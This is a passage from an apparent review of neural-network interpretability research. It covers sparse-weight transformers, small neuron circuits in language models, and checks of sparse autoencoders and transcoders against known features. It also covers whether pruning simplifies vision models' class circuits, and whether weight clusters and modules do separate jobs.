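The researchers then searched for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It reached 95% of that probability with only 11 MLP neurons left on and all others set to zero, and 20% with only those 11 set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to single words of the prompt, one to a character's hunger, and the later ones to verbs and to "eat". When the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs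 such as "spin" became more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same 95% standard. The median size was 12.

These circuits look as small as the 12-node string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, but they explain less. Each covers one prompt instead of all the examples of a task and leaves out the attention heads that moved information between the words.

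### Checking autoencoders against known neurons

In an ordinary model, the true features are unknown, so nobody can check whether an SAE has found them. In the Sparse Transformer, an MLP layer's output is by construction a sum of at most 8 vectors, one for each active neuron, from a known set of 8,192. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. They then looked for the learned direction closest to each neuron's true output vector.

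The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. A dictionary of random directions would reach about 0.24, because the closest of 8,192 candidates will be slightly similar by chance. The transcoder also had the smaller error, 0.010 against 0.038, although it had the harder task of predicting an output it was not given. It still did better when the researchers varied the number of active features and the method of enforcing sparsity.

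The SAE could have matched the layer perfectly by learning the true vectors. Instead, it found other directions that rebuilt the output fairly well. A sparse and accurate code for a model's activations may therefore differ from the one the model uses.

### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, a dense network is in effect a compressed version of a much wider sparse one. Earlier tests of this idea used toy models whose features the experimenters had defined, but Korznikov and colleagues used features learned from text. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy a layer of 8,192 sparse neurons. After 50,000 training steps, the dense MLP's normalized error was 0.078.

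For each teacher neuron, they calculated the average activation of every student neuron whenever that teacher neuron was active. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical student neuron responded to. These figures are consistent, because if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is used by 160 teacher neurons on average.

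One student neuron combined four unrelated jobs. It helped to predict:

- parts of the body after "own";
- verbs after "they";
- "again" or "in" after "together";
- expressions of time after "upon".

Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to share student neurons. The student's weights were also partly predictable from the teacher's. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of its teacher neurons, giving more influence to those it responded to most. The cosine similarity between this average and the student neuron's own weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the matches.

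The experiment shows how compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because this student was trained to copy a sparse teacher, while a model trained directly on text may not approximate any wider sparse network.

### Small sets of neurons in ordinary models

Others doubt that ordinary models need a new set of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) reports that the existing neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model from Meta, give circuits as small as those made of SAE features.

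They used a standard test of grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 such pairs to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test the choice. The score was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. They ranked each neuron by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

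where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two sentences of a pair, and the last factor is the slope of the score $m$ with respect to the neuron. They then kept the top neurons and applied mean ablation to the others.

Two choices made the circuits small. The first was to use the activations between the two weight matrices of an MLP layer. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning because the residual stream can rotate freely. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to calculate the slopes with RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, so the rest is linear and one backward pass is enough. The final tests used the original, unfrozen model. With both changes, about 200 of some 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which closed the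 gap with SAE features.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of their 50 questions about capitals, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead.

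If this holds more widely, people can study existing models without training an SAE or a sparse network. But a circuit with few neurons may still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80% of the original score. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are fewer than a tenth of those the method selected.

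### Dense connections between sparse features

Advocates of sparse weights have two replies. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that methods such as SAEs probably find features that explain statistical patterns in the activations, rather than the features that the model's own computations use. Suppose a layer stores the colour and shape of an object, and later layers read the two separately. An SAE that may use only one feature at a time would learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". This code is sparser than separate features for colour and shape, but it hides how the model works. In the comments on the post, its defenders agree that the argument isn't conclusive. The SAE's result in the test on the Sparse Transformer supports the argument, while the transcoder's better result suggests that imitating the computation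 helps.

The other reply is that even the right features may have dense connections. Under superposition, a neuron that reads the direction for "Texas" will also pick up a little of every feature whose direction is slightly similar. Researchers call these small accidental connections *interference weights*. They hardly matter on any one input, since nearly all the features are off. But they make it hard to work out what a feature does across all inputs, because they can't easily be told apart from the useful connections. Gao and colleagues note that the overall weights between transcoder features are noisy for this purpose, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit.

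Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to thin out the connections without changing the model. They compare the problem to reading computer code, where a function with 5 inputs is much easier to understand than one with 32,000. Their method trains two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. Each has $k = 32$ active features per token. The *Jacobian* $J$ is a table of slopes, in which $J_{ij}$ measures how quickly output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ does. Training minimises

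$$\text{error of both SAEs} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for 1,000 tokens. But only the 32 active features on each side matter, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token. Training a pair of SAEs this way takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia-410m, another small language model, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reconstructions were only slightly worse than those of ordinary SAEs, and the features scored about the same for readability. The slopes were sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, so this measure reflects what a model has learned, unlike the automatic description scores.

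A slope describes only small changes, but here it usually predicted larger ones too. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1 from a typical value of 2.5, the slope predicted nearly the right size of change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs of input and output features.

The result is still far from a sparse network. The penalty makes slopes small but not exactly zero, and the share of slopes above a fixed threshold would fall even if all of them just shrank. The method handles one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs of features generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting such pairs properly a subtle problem and leave it to later work.

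### Using both kinds of sparsity

A network can have both sparse weights and sparse activations. Gao and colleagues varied three settings of their weight-sparse transformers one at a time: the number of nonzero weights, the total size of the model and the share of activations kept. Making activations sparser at first improved the trade-off between prediction error and circuit size, but making them too sparse worsened it. They measured circuit size by the number of edges, so having fewer active nodes on each input did not itself count as an improvement.

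Sparse weights also reduced the need for sparse activations. Gao and colleagues report that with sparser weights, a model can have more active nodes before they become polysemantic. As the weights became sparser, activations in the residual stream did too, without any extra pressure. These activations are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large.

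On one measure, sparser weights made the nodes harder to describe. A node is easiest to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off. To test how nearly this held, Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values and measured how well the circuit still did its task. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally performed better after the replacement. A model with few connections may have to encode more information in the strength of each activation. The bracket counter, for example, has a node with three meaningful levels: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

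## The case against: pruning a trained network does not simplify its decisions

Gao and colleagues found small circuits in models trained with sparse weights, but training such models takes far more compute than training dense ones. Pruning a trained network takes much less compute and can remove most of its weights with little loss of accuracy. If sparse weights were enough to make a network understandable, a pruned network should be easier to understand than the dense one it came from. Researchers have checked this for single neurons, features and whole decisions, and have mostly found no improvement.

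### Single units in pruned image classifiers

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possible effects of pruning: it could uncover a simpler function hidden among unnecessary weights, force several concepts into the same units, or make no difference. They pruned ResNet-50 in rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and retraining the network. The number of units never changed, so a pruned network could have as many readable units as before.

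They counted readable units with *network dissection*, which uses images whose pixels are labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. The method compares the areas where a unit is unusually active with the areas that show a concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two cover. This is a low bar, because if a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and 1,000 pixels show dogs, an overlap of 100 pixels is enough.

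Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units near the end of the network. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, so pruning to that point neither helped nor harmed this kind of interpretability. The number then fell gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy also began to fall. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept.

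Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network that contains the cat-and-car neuron. They removed single weights, whole filters or the input channels of filters. They measured interpretability with an automatic score, which estimates how easily someone who has seen images that activate a unit strongly or weakly could predict its response to new images. The score's correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092.

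Some of their networks weren't retrained after pruning and were right just 0.1% of the time, yet scored high. A unit that responds to red is easy to predict even in a network that can't classify anything, so the score couldn't have shown whether the network's decisions had become simpler.

Other measures give mixed results. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) used attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction. In two ResNets, light pruning (15% and 25.8% of the weights) improved both accuracy and the share of highlighting that fell on the object. In the vision transformer ViT-B/32, no amount of pruning improved both.

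Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured how much of language models' activations a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This share fell from 0.367 to 0.241 in Gemma 3 1B with 60% of its weights removed, which they read as a sign of simpler activations. It rose from 0.356 to 0.487 in Llama 3.2 1B with 50% removed by a different method. The Gemma result is weak evidence of simplification because the pruned model hardly worked. Pruning had raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64 to more than 110,000.

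### Circuits for whole decisions

None of these measures shows how much of a network takes part in a decision. Zhang measured this in DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The main pruning method was *Wanda*, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. After removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang trained the models for two more passes through the data to recover accuracy, some on the correct labels (*finetuning*) and others on the dense model's outputs (*distillation*).

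Zhang also finetuned a dense copy the same way to separate the effects of finetuning from those of pruning. Accuracy was 83.7% for the original, 81.6% for the finetuned dense copy, 80.4% after 70% pruning with finetuning and 61.5% after 90%.

Pruning did make the weights more modular. The normalized cut was below that of shuffled copies by 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning without pruning left the gap at 0.27. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33, so most of the increase over the dense model came from which weights pruning had removed.

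The next step was to find a *class circuit* for each of 100 classes, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to the class. Zhang used learned switches and mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues did, with precautions against known faults of circuit search. One was to compare only circuits that match their models equally well. Zhang measured this with *Cohen's kappa*,

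$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose the model assigns 30 of 100 images to a class. A circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it on 70 images, but its kappa is 0. A circuit that finds 20 of the 30 and makes no other mistakes agrees on 90 and has a kappa of 0.74.

For each class, Zhang trimmed the other models' circuits until they were only as faithful as the least faithful model's circuit. The dense model's circuit for "American alligator", for example, shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

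| Model | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model | Shared core relative to circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | – | 0.177 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 15.6% | 30 of 100 | 0.181 |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 15.8% | 31 of 100 | 0.184 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 15.9% | 35 of 100 | 0.196 |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 15.8% | 32 of 100 | 0.197 |

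The *shared core* consists of the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. The last column barely changed at 70% pruning and rose by about 11% at 90% pruning, but it would have fallen if pruning had separated the classes from one another. The circuits are also far too large for a person to read, with or without pruning, since 15% of the model's nodes is about 11,100.

The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's, and finetuning explains only part of the increase. In a separate comparison, the finetuned dense model needed 0.24 percentage points more nodes than the original, and the 70% pruned and finetuned model needed another 0.58 points.

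However, some of the growth in circuit size may come from the test. When Zhang fixed a random tenth of the nodes at their average activations (mean ablation), the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned models kept about half and the 90% pruned models kept almost none. Models this fragile may need larger circuits just to keep working under mean ablation. When Zhang instead replaced the removed nodes' activations with those from other images, the circuits of the distilled 90% model were no longer clearly larger. The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

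### Three to nine times fewer weights

The same circuits look much simpler when we count weights instead of nodes. We can see why by following 1,000 weights of the dense model through pruning.

| | Dense | 70% pruned, finetuned | 90% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left in the model | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Share that belongs to an average class circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Weights in the circuit | 228 | 73 | 25 |
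| Reduction from dense | – | 3.1 times | 9.1 times |

Pruning 70% or 90% of the weights evenly across the model would leave each circuit with 3.3 or 10 times fewer weights. The actual reductions are slightly smaller. The circuits have fewer weights because the whole model does, and each decision still involves as many nodes as before.

The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found is also in the number of edges, so it doesn't directly contradict Zhang's result. Comparing the two would require counting the nodes in Gao's models too.

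### Restoring the weights of a circuit

One objection is that these circuits may have little to do with how the model decides, which would make their size irrelevant. Zhang tested this by pruning the dense model to 70% without retraining, which lowered the log-probability it gave to the correct class. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights to their old values, either from the class's own circuit in the dense model or from elsewhere, and left the rest of the model pruned.

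Restoring weights from each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, summed over the 100 classes. Three controls each undid at most 42%: restoring as many weights from the circuits of other classes, restoring as many from random sets of nodes, and restoring weights outside the circuit that matched the circuit's restored weights in layer and pruning score. With magnitude pruning, restoring weights from the class's own circuit undid 81%.

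Pruning cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's circuit brought it back to 92%. On average, the restored weights were 3.6% of those in the transformer's layers.

Zhang also tried choosing weights by their estimated importance for the class, without using a circuit. The best of these methods undid 65% of the damage, so the circuits contain information that simpler scores miss. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy after 90% pruning. These results are good evidence that the dense model's circuits contain much of what each class depends on. The size comparison also relies on the pruned models' circuits, but Zhang didn't run the restoration test on those.

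### What finetuning changes by itself

Zhang also compared neurons, autoencoder features and attribution maps. At 70% sparsity, finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons.

The neuron scores show how this can mislead. *Discriminability* measures how well a neuron's activation separates images of a class from other images, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.853 in the dense model and 0.791 in the 70% pruned and finetuned model, so pruning appears to have made the neurons less specific. But the finetuned dense model scored 0.773. Finetuning caused the whole loss, and pruning reversed a little of it. (In DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, pruning lowered the score further.)

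Finetuning has such wide effects because it changes the model's predictions. It raised average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 in the dense model, and the 70% pruned model ended at 0.86. One score for attribution maps is computed by adding pixels to a blank image in order of their supposed importance and recording the model's confidence as they are added. A more confident model gets a higher score even if the map is no better.

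Another score measures how quickly a model's confidence falls when the most important pixels are removed first, with a faster fall counting as better. Pruned models scored better because they were more fragile. Their confidence also fell faster when Zhang removed pixels in random order, and the maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%.

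### How far the result reaches

Zhang studied two vision transformers trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and removed only individual weights. The 100 classes were selected by hand, and the circuit comparisons in DeiT-B used 20 of them. The error margins reflect differences between classes but not between repeated finetuning runs or circuit searches.

The circuit sizes also depend on the search settings. Doubling the penalty on nodes shrank the dense model's circuits for 20 classes from 15.1% of the nodes to 7.5%, though the pruned models' circuits were still larger. The treatment of layer normalization matters more. In the main results, Zhang prevented layer normalization from amplifying the remaining nodes. Without this restriction, the pruned models' circuits were slightly smaller than the dense model's, although the difference could be due to chance.

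### Sparse training against pruning

Zhang suggests that training under sparsity can organise a network's computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning only thins out a computation learned with dense weights. In Gao and colleagues' procedure, connections are already scarce while the model is learning, and deleted weights can return. In Zhang's models, each decision already involved thousands of nodes before pruning. Neither pruning method takes into account which class a weight serves, and deleted weights stayed at zero during the short recovery training. Other results only partly fit this hypothesis.

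Frankle and Bau's networks relearned almost everything with the pruned weights already set to zero, yet they didn't gain interpretable units. This is some evidence against the hypothesis. However, the weights to prune were chosen using networks that had finished training with more connections, and Frankle and Bau examined units rather than circuits.

A densely trained model can still reorganise if later training rewards sparsity. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, finetuned existing language models with a penalty on the links through which attention moves information between tokens. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of these links, and its prediction error hardly changed. Circuits in the sparsified models had up to 100 times fewer edges and up to four times fewer attention heads. But the penalty applied to attention links rather than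 weights, which stayed dense.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get sparse weights from a dense model without training a new model from scratch. The method replaces each weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ becomes a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

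They factorized all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 this way and then finetuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model that had about as many nonzero weights but was trained to be sparse from the start. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, removing the circuits hurt the factorized model's performance but barely affected the sparse-trained model's.

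So dense training doesn't rule out small circuits. Zhang points out that factorization creates new units while pruning keeps the old ones, which may be why only factorization helps. The comparison also used a sparse-trained model in which about a third of the weights were nonzero, far more than the one in a thousand in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

As a direct test, Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights. Researchers could then extract its class circuits in the same way and compare them with those of a dense model of similar accuracy. If the sparse-trained model used clearly fewer nodes at equal fidelity, that would support the hypothesis. If it used about as many, the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results would more likely come from counting edges instead of nodes, or from the difference between the tasks (choosing a closing quotation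 mark versus recognising an alligator).

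## Do clusters of weights do separate jobs?

Pruning made the weights of Zhang's vision transformers more modular, but modular weights help people understand a network mainly if each cluster has its own job. We can't determine this from the weights alone, since two networks with identical weights may differ in what their parts do.

### Two networks with the same weights

The sparse toy network that scores cats and cars has six weights, all equal to 1. Suppose we keep these weights but change the inputs. Two cameras now photograph the same object, and each half of the network receives whisker and fur inputs from a different camera. Each half produces a cat score, and the network uses the higher of the two.

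| | Cat-and-car network | Two-camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized cut | 0 | 0 |
| Left half computes | whiskers + fur | whiskers + fur |
| Right half computes | wheels + windows | whiskers + fur |
| Cat score for a complete cat | 2 | 2 |
| The same score without the left half | 0 | 2 |

The two-camera network splits perfectly into two halves, but both do the same job. To find out whether clusters do different jobs, researchers have to run the network. In a *lesion* test, they remove a cluster and see which outputs get worse. Removing the left half of the cat-and-car network ruins the cat score but doesn't affect the car score. Removing the left half of the two-camera network doesn't change its output.

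Researchers can also learn a *weight mask* for each subtask, which keeps only the weights that the subtask needs, and check whether the masks overlap. The masks for cats and cars would have no weights in common. But separate masks don't prove that the jobs differ, because a cat mask for the two-camera network needs only one half, and two attempts to learn it could keep different halves.

*Probing* measures how much information a module's activations contain about a subtask. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict the subtask's answer from those activations alone. In the two-camera network, the classifier could recognise cats from either half.

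### Removing clusters from image classifiers

Hod, Filan, Casper and colleagues ran lesion tests on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They used the weights to group neurons into clusters, then split each cluster by layer. Removing part of a layer can do damage whichever neurons it contains, so they compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

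For each group, they measured the overall loss of accuracy and the gap between the classes that lost most and least. A group that specialises in a few classes should have a large gap. They also generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, since a strong response to one image suggests that the neurons detect related things. In the table, 1 means the same as random groups, and 1.05 means about 10% higher.

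| Network | Accuracy lost | Gap between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

In all five networks, the typical cluster was less specialised by class than a random group. In the MLP and VGG-16, removing it did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly across the classes.

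Hod and colleagues report that clusters whose removal did a lot of damage were more common than chance would predict, even in networks where removing the typical cluster did little damage. They recommend using clustering to pick out groups for closer study.

They also conclude that clusters tend to perform coherent subtasks, though these subtasks don't correspond to individual classes. Their evidence is the clusters' responses to generated images, which were less than 10% stronger than those of random groups in every row above. Other ways of clustering gave stronger results, especially grouping neurons that are active together. A cluster of near-duplicate neurons would also score well. Hod and colleagues doubt that duplicates fully explain the results, because VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, did better on many measures.

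In a demonstration using the same kind of two-digit sums as Filan and colleagues, almost all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one side of the picture. Dividing up the input this way doesn't give the clusters separate jobs, because recognising a digit is the same job on either side.

### One mask for each subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether networks learn a repeated job once or twice. They froze a trained network, gave every weight an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep one subtask working with as few weights as possible. They put the switches on weights instead of neurons because two computations can share a neuron and still use different weights.

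In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. An extra input selected the operation. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the network had partly separated the operations. When only the addition weights were kept, a feedforward network tended to add even when the extra input selected multiplication.

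In another experiment, a network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ using separate inputs and outputs. It could have learned addition once and used it for both sums. To make this possible in the feedforward network, Csordás and colleagues presented one pair of numbers at a time. They then removed all the weights that the mask for one sum had kept. The LSTM in the table is a recurrent network.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
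|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Each set serves its own output, so the two would look like specialised modules in a lesion test. Someone studying the network would have to work out both sets to discover that they do the same thing. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They also saw little sharing when they trained a network on different scrambled versions of the handwritten digits in turn. The network mostly used new weights for each version until it ran out of free ones.

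They also found weights that matter for a single class. For each class in CIFAR-10, they trained a mask on the other nine. Accuracy on the excluded class dropped sharply, while the other classes lost little. Without the weights needed only for airplanes, for example, networks mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. An image classifier can therefore have class-specific parts even if clustering its neurons doesn't reveal them.

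Masks need careful interpretation because training a mask can produce a working subnetwork even from random weights. Béna and Goodman (2021) checked for this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

### Modules with few links between them

Béna and Goodman built modules into their networks so that they could control how separate the modules were. Each network had two recurrent modules with dense connections inside them, and each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether exactly one of them was odd. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

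If $p$ is the share of possible links between the modules that exist, the structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

With two modules of equal size, $Q$ can't exceed 0.5. The 2021 networks had 100 neurons per module, so 10,000 links were possible in each direction.

| Links in each direction | $p$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
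| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

On two of three measures, specialisation started to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose from the start but stayed low until $Q$ reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman conclude that a network with a $Q$ of 0.35 may have almost no functional specialisation.

They extended the work with smaller modules and more variations. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, mainly used probes, with the score

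$$F = \frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}{1 - 0.1}$$

for each module. $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are a probe's accuracies on the module's own digit and on the other module's digit, and 0.1 is the accuracy of guessing. If a probe gets 91% of a module's own digits right and 19% of the other's, the score is 0.8. Specialisation was again weak even above a $Q$ of 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum.

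Other conditions mattered as well:

- **Separable inputs.** If the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialise, because one digit gave away the other.
- **Scarce resources.** Fewer neurons and fewer links both encouraged specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both.
- **Outputs.** If the modules had separate outputs and the more confident one decided, a single module often made all the decisions and had to know both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, though their measures miss it.
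- **Time.** Specialisation dropped as soon as the modules exchanged signals over many links.

The last result also shows a weakness of probes. A module may contain information about the other digit because it received it from the other module, without helping to recognise that digit. Low scores may therefore partly reflect communication between the modules rather than both modules doing both jobs.

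Few ordinary networks are nearly as separated as these modules needed to be. At a $Q$ of 0.49, about 1% of a module's connections lead to the other module. In Filan and colleagues' most clusterable pruned MLPs, about two-thirds of a typical group's edge strength was in connections to other groups. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts connections between two modules and the second adds up connection strengths across twelve groups.

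Differences in function may also appear before differences in structure. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks were trained to reduce the information shared between two groups of neurons. The groups developed different functions first and separate connections later. Without this pressure, in a memory task with two independent channels, neurons responded to a mixture of both channels.

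### Training the weights to separate

Golechha and colleagues trained networks directly for structural modularity. They divided layers into four arbitrary blocks of neurons and added a reward for keeping the squared weight inside the blocks. A small transformer still learned modular addition completely when every part of it was fully separated into blocks.

They then ran two kinds of lesion. Keeping one block and switching off the others shows whether the block is sufficient for a class, and switching off only that block shows whether it is necessary. On CIFAR-10, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, networks trained without the reward also had blocks that specialised in particular classes, and the reward didn't increase this specialisation. In Gemma, a Google language model that they trained further on chemistry, blocks hardly specialised with or without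 the reward. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a block usually couldn't make a correct prediction alone.

Golechha and colleagues report smaller circuits on CIFAR-10. Circuits could shrink even if the blocks were unspecialised, because removing connections between blocks leaves fewer routes for a circuit to include. The tests covered only certain classes and topics, so the blocks may still specialise at some other level of detail.

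### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) made groups of neurons compete for inputs, without constraining the weights. It divided a layer into modules, usually four, and kept only the most active module for each image. An extra training term, which didn't use the class labels, favoured a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules across images.

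On 100 classes from ImageNet, the network was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. Classes of the same broad kind shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. The *mutual information* between class and winning module is 0 if they are unrelated and can reach 1.39 with four modules. It was 0.65 in this network, 0.04 in the ordinary one, and 0.05 in one trained with Golechha and colleagues' reward.

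Rossigneux and Haroun also removed modules. They assigned each class to the module that won most of its images, then compared the accuracy lost on the removed module's classes with the accuracy lost on all other classes. Here are the average losses, in percentage points, for two layers in networks with four modules per layer.

| Layer | Training | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Classes of the largest module |
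|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 28 |
| Second | Reward for clusters | 37.4 | 15.5 | 69 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 39 |
| Third | Competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 28 |
| Third | Reward for clusters | 24.5 | 10.6 | 86 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 45 |

Competition looks less effective when measured by lesions than by mutual information. In the second layer, the difference between a module's own classes and other classes was about 11 points with both competition and ordinary training, and 22 points with the reward for clusters. Competition had the largest difference only in the third layer. Its clearest advantage is that it divided the classes evenly among modules, whereas with the reward for clusters, one module in the third layer had 86 of the 100 classes. These figures come from a single training run of each kind.

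The more important comparison is with a network that Rossigneux and Haroun trained with the extra term but with all the modules left on. Its modules also came to favour particular classes, but the network lost accuracy when only the winner stayed on during testing, because each module had learned to depend on the others. In the sparsely trained network, the winner had operated without the other modules from the start of training, so it still worked without them in testing.

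Studying one module at a time requires modules that work alone, which a class preference doesn't guarantee. The effect in this experiment came from sparse activations, so it is no evidence that sparse weights would do the same. The experiment also covered at most three layers of a network.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a job. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* reports little agreement between clusters based on what activates the neurons and clusters based on how the neurons affect the output. A cluster could therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. This might be true of the first-layer clusters for two-digit pictures.

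A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in weight sparsity on a task with known parts. The parts should share outputs, because separate outputs, as in Shi and colleagues' multitask study, already divide the work. Researchers would choose the clusters from the weights before looking at activations, and compare them with random groups of the same size in the same layers. A cluster with its own job should be necessary for one part of the task and matter little for the rest. It should also be able to do that part with the other clusters frozen, and no other cluster should contain a copy of it.

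*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports a similar check on synthetic models with known circuits. Its method groups pieces of a network that tend to matter for the same inputs, and it recovered the circuits. Because the method uses the network's behaviour on inputs, this doesn't show that clustering the weights alone would work.

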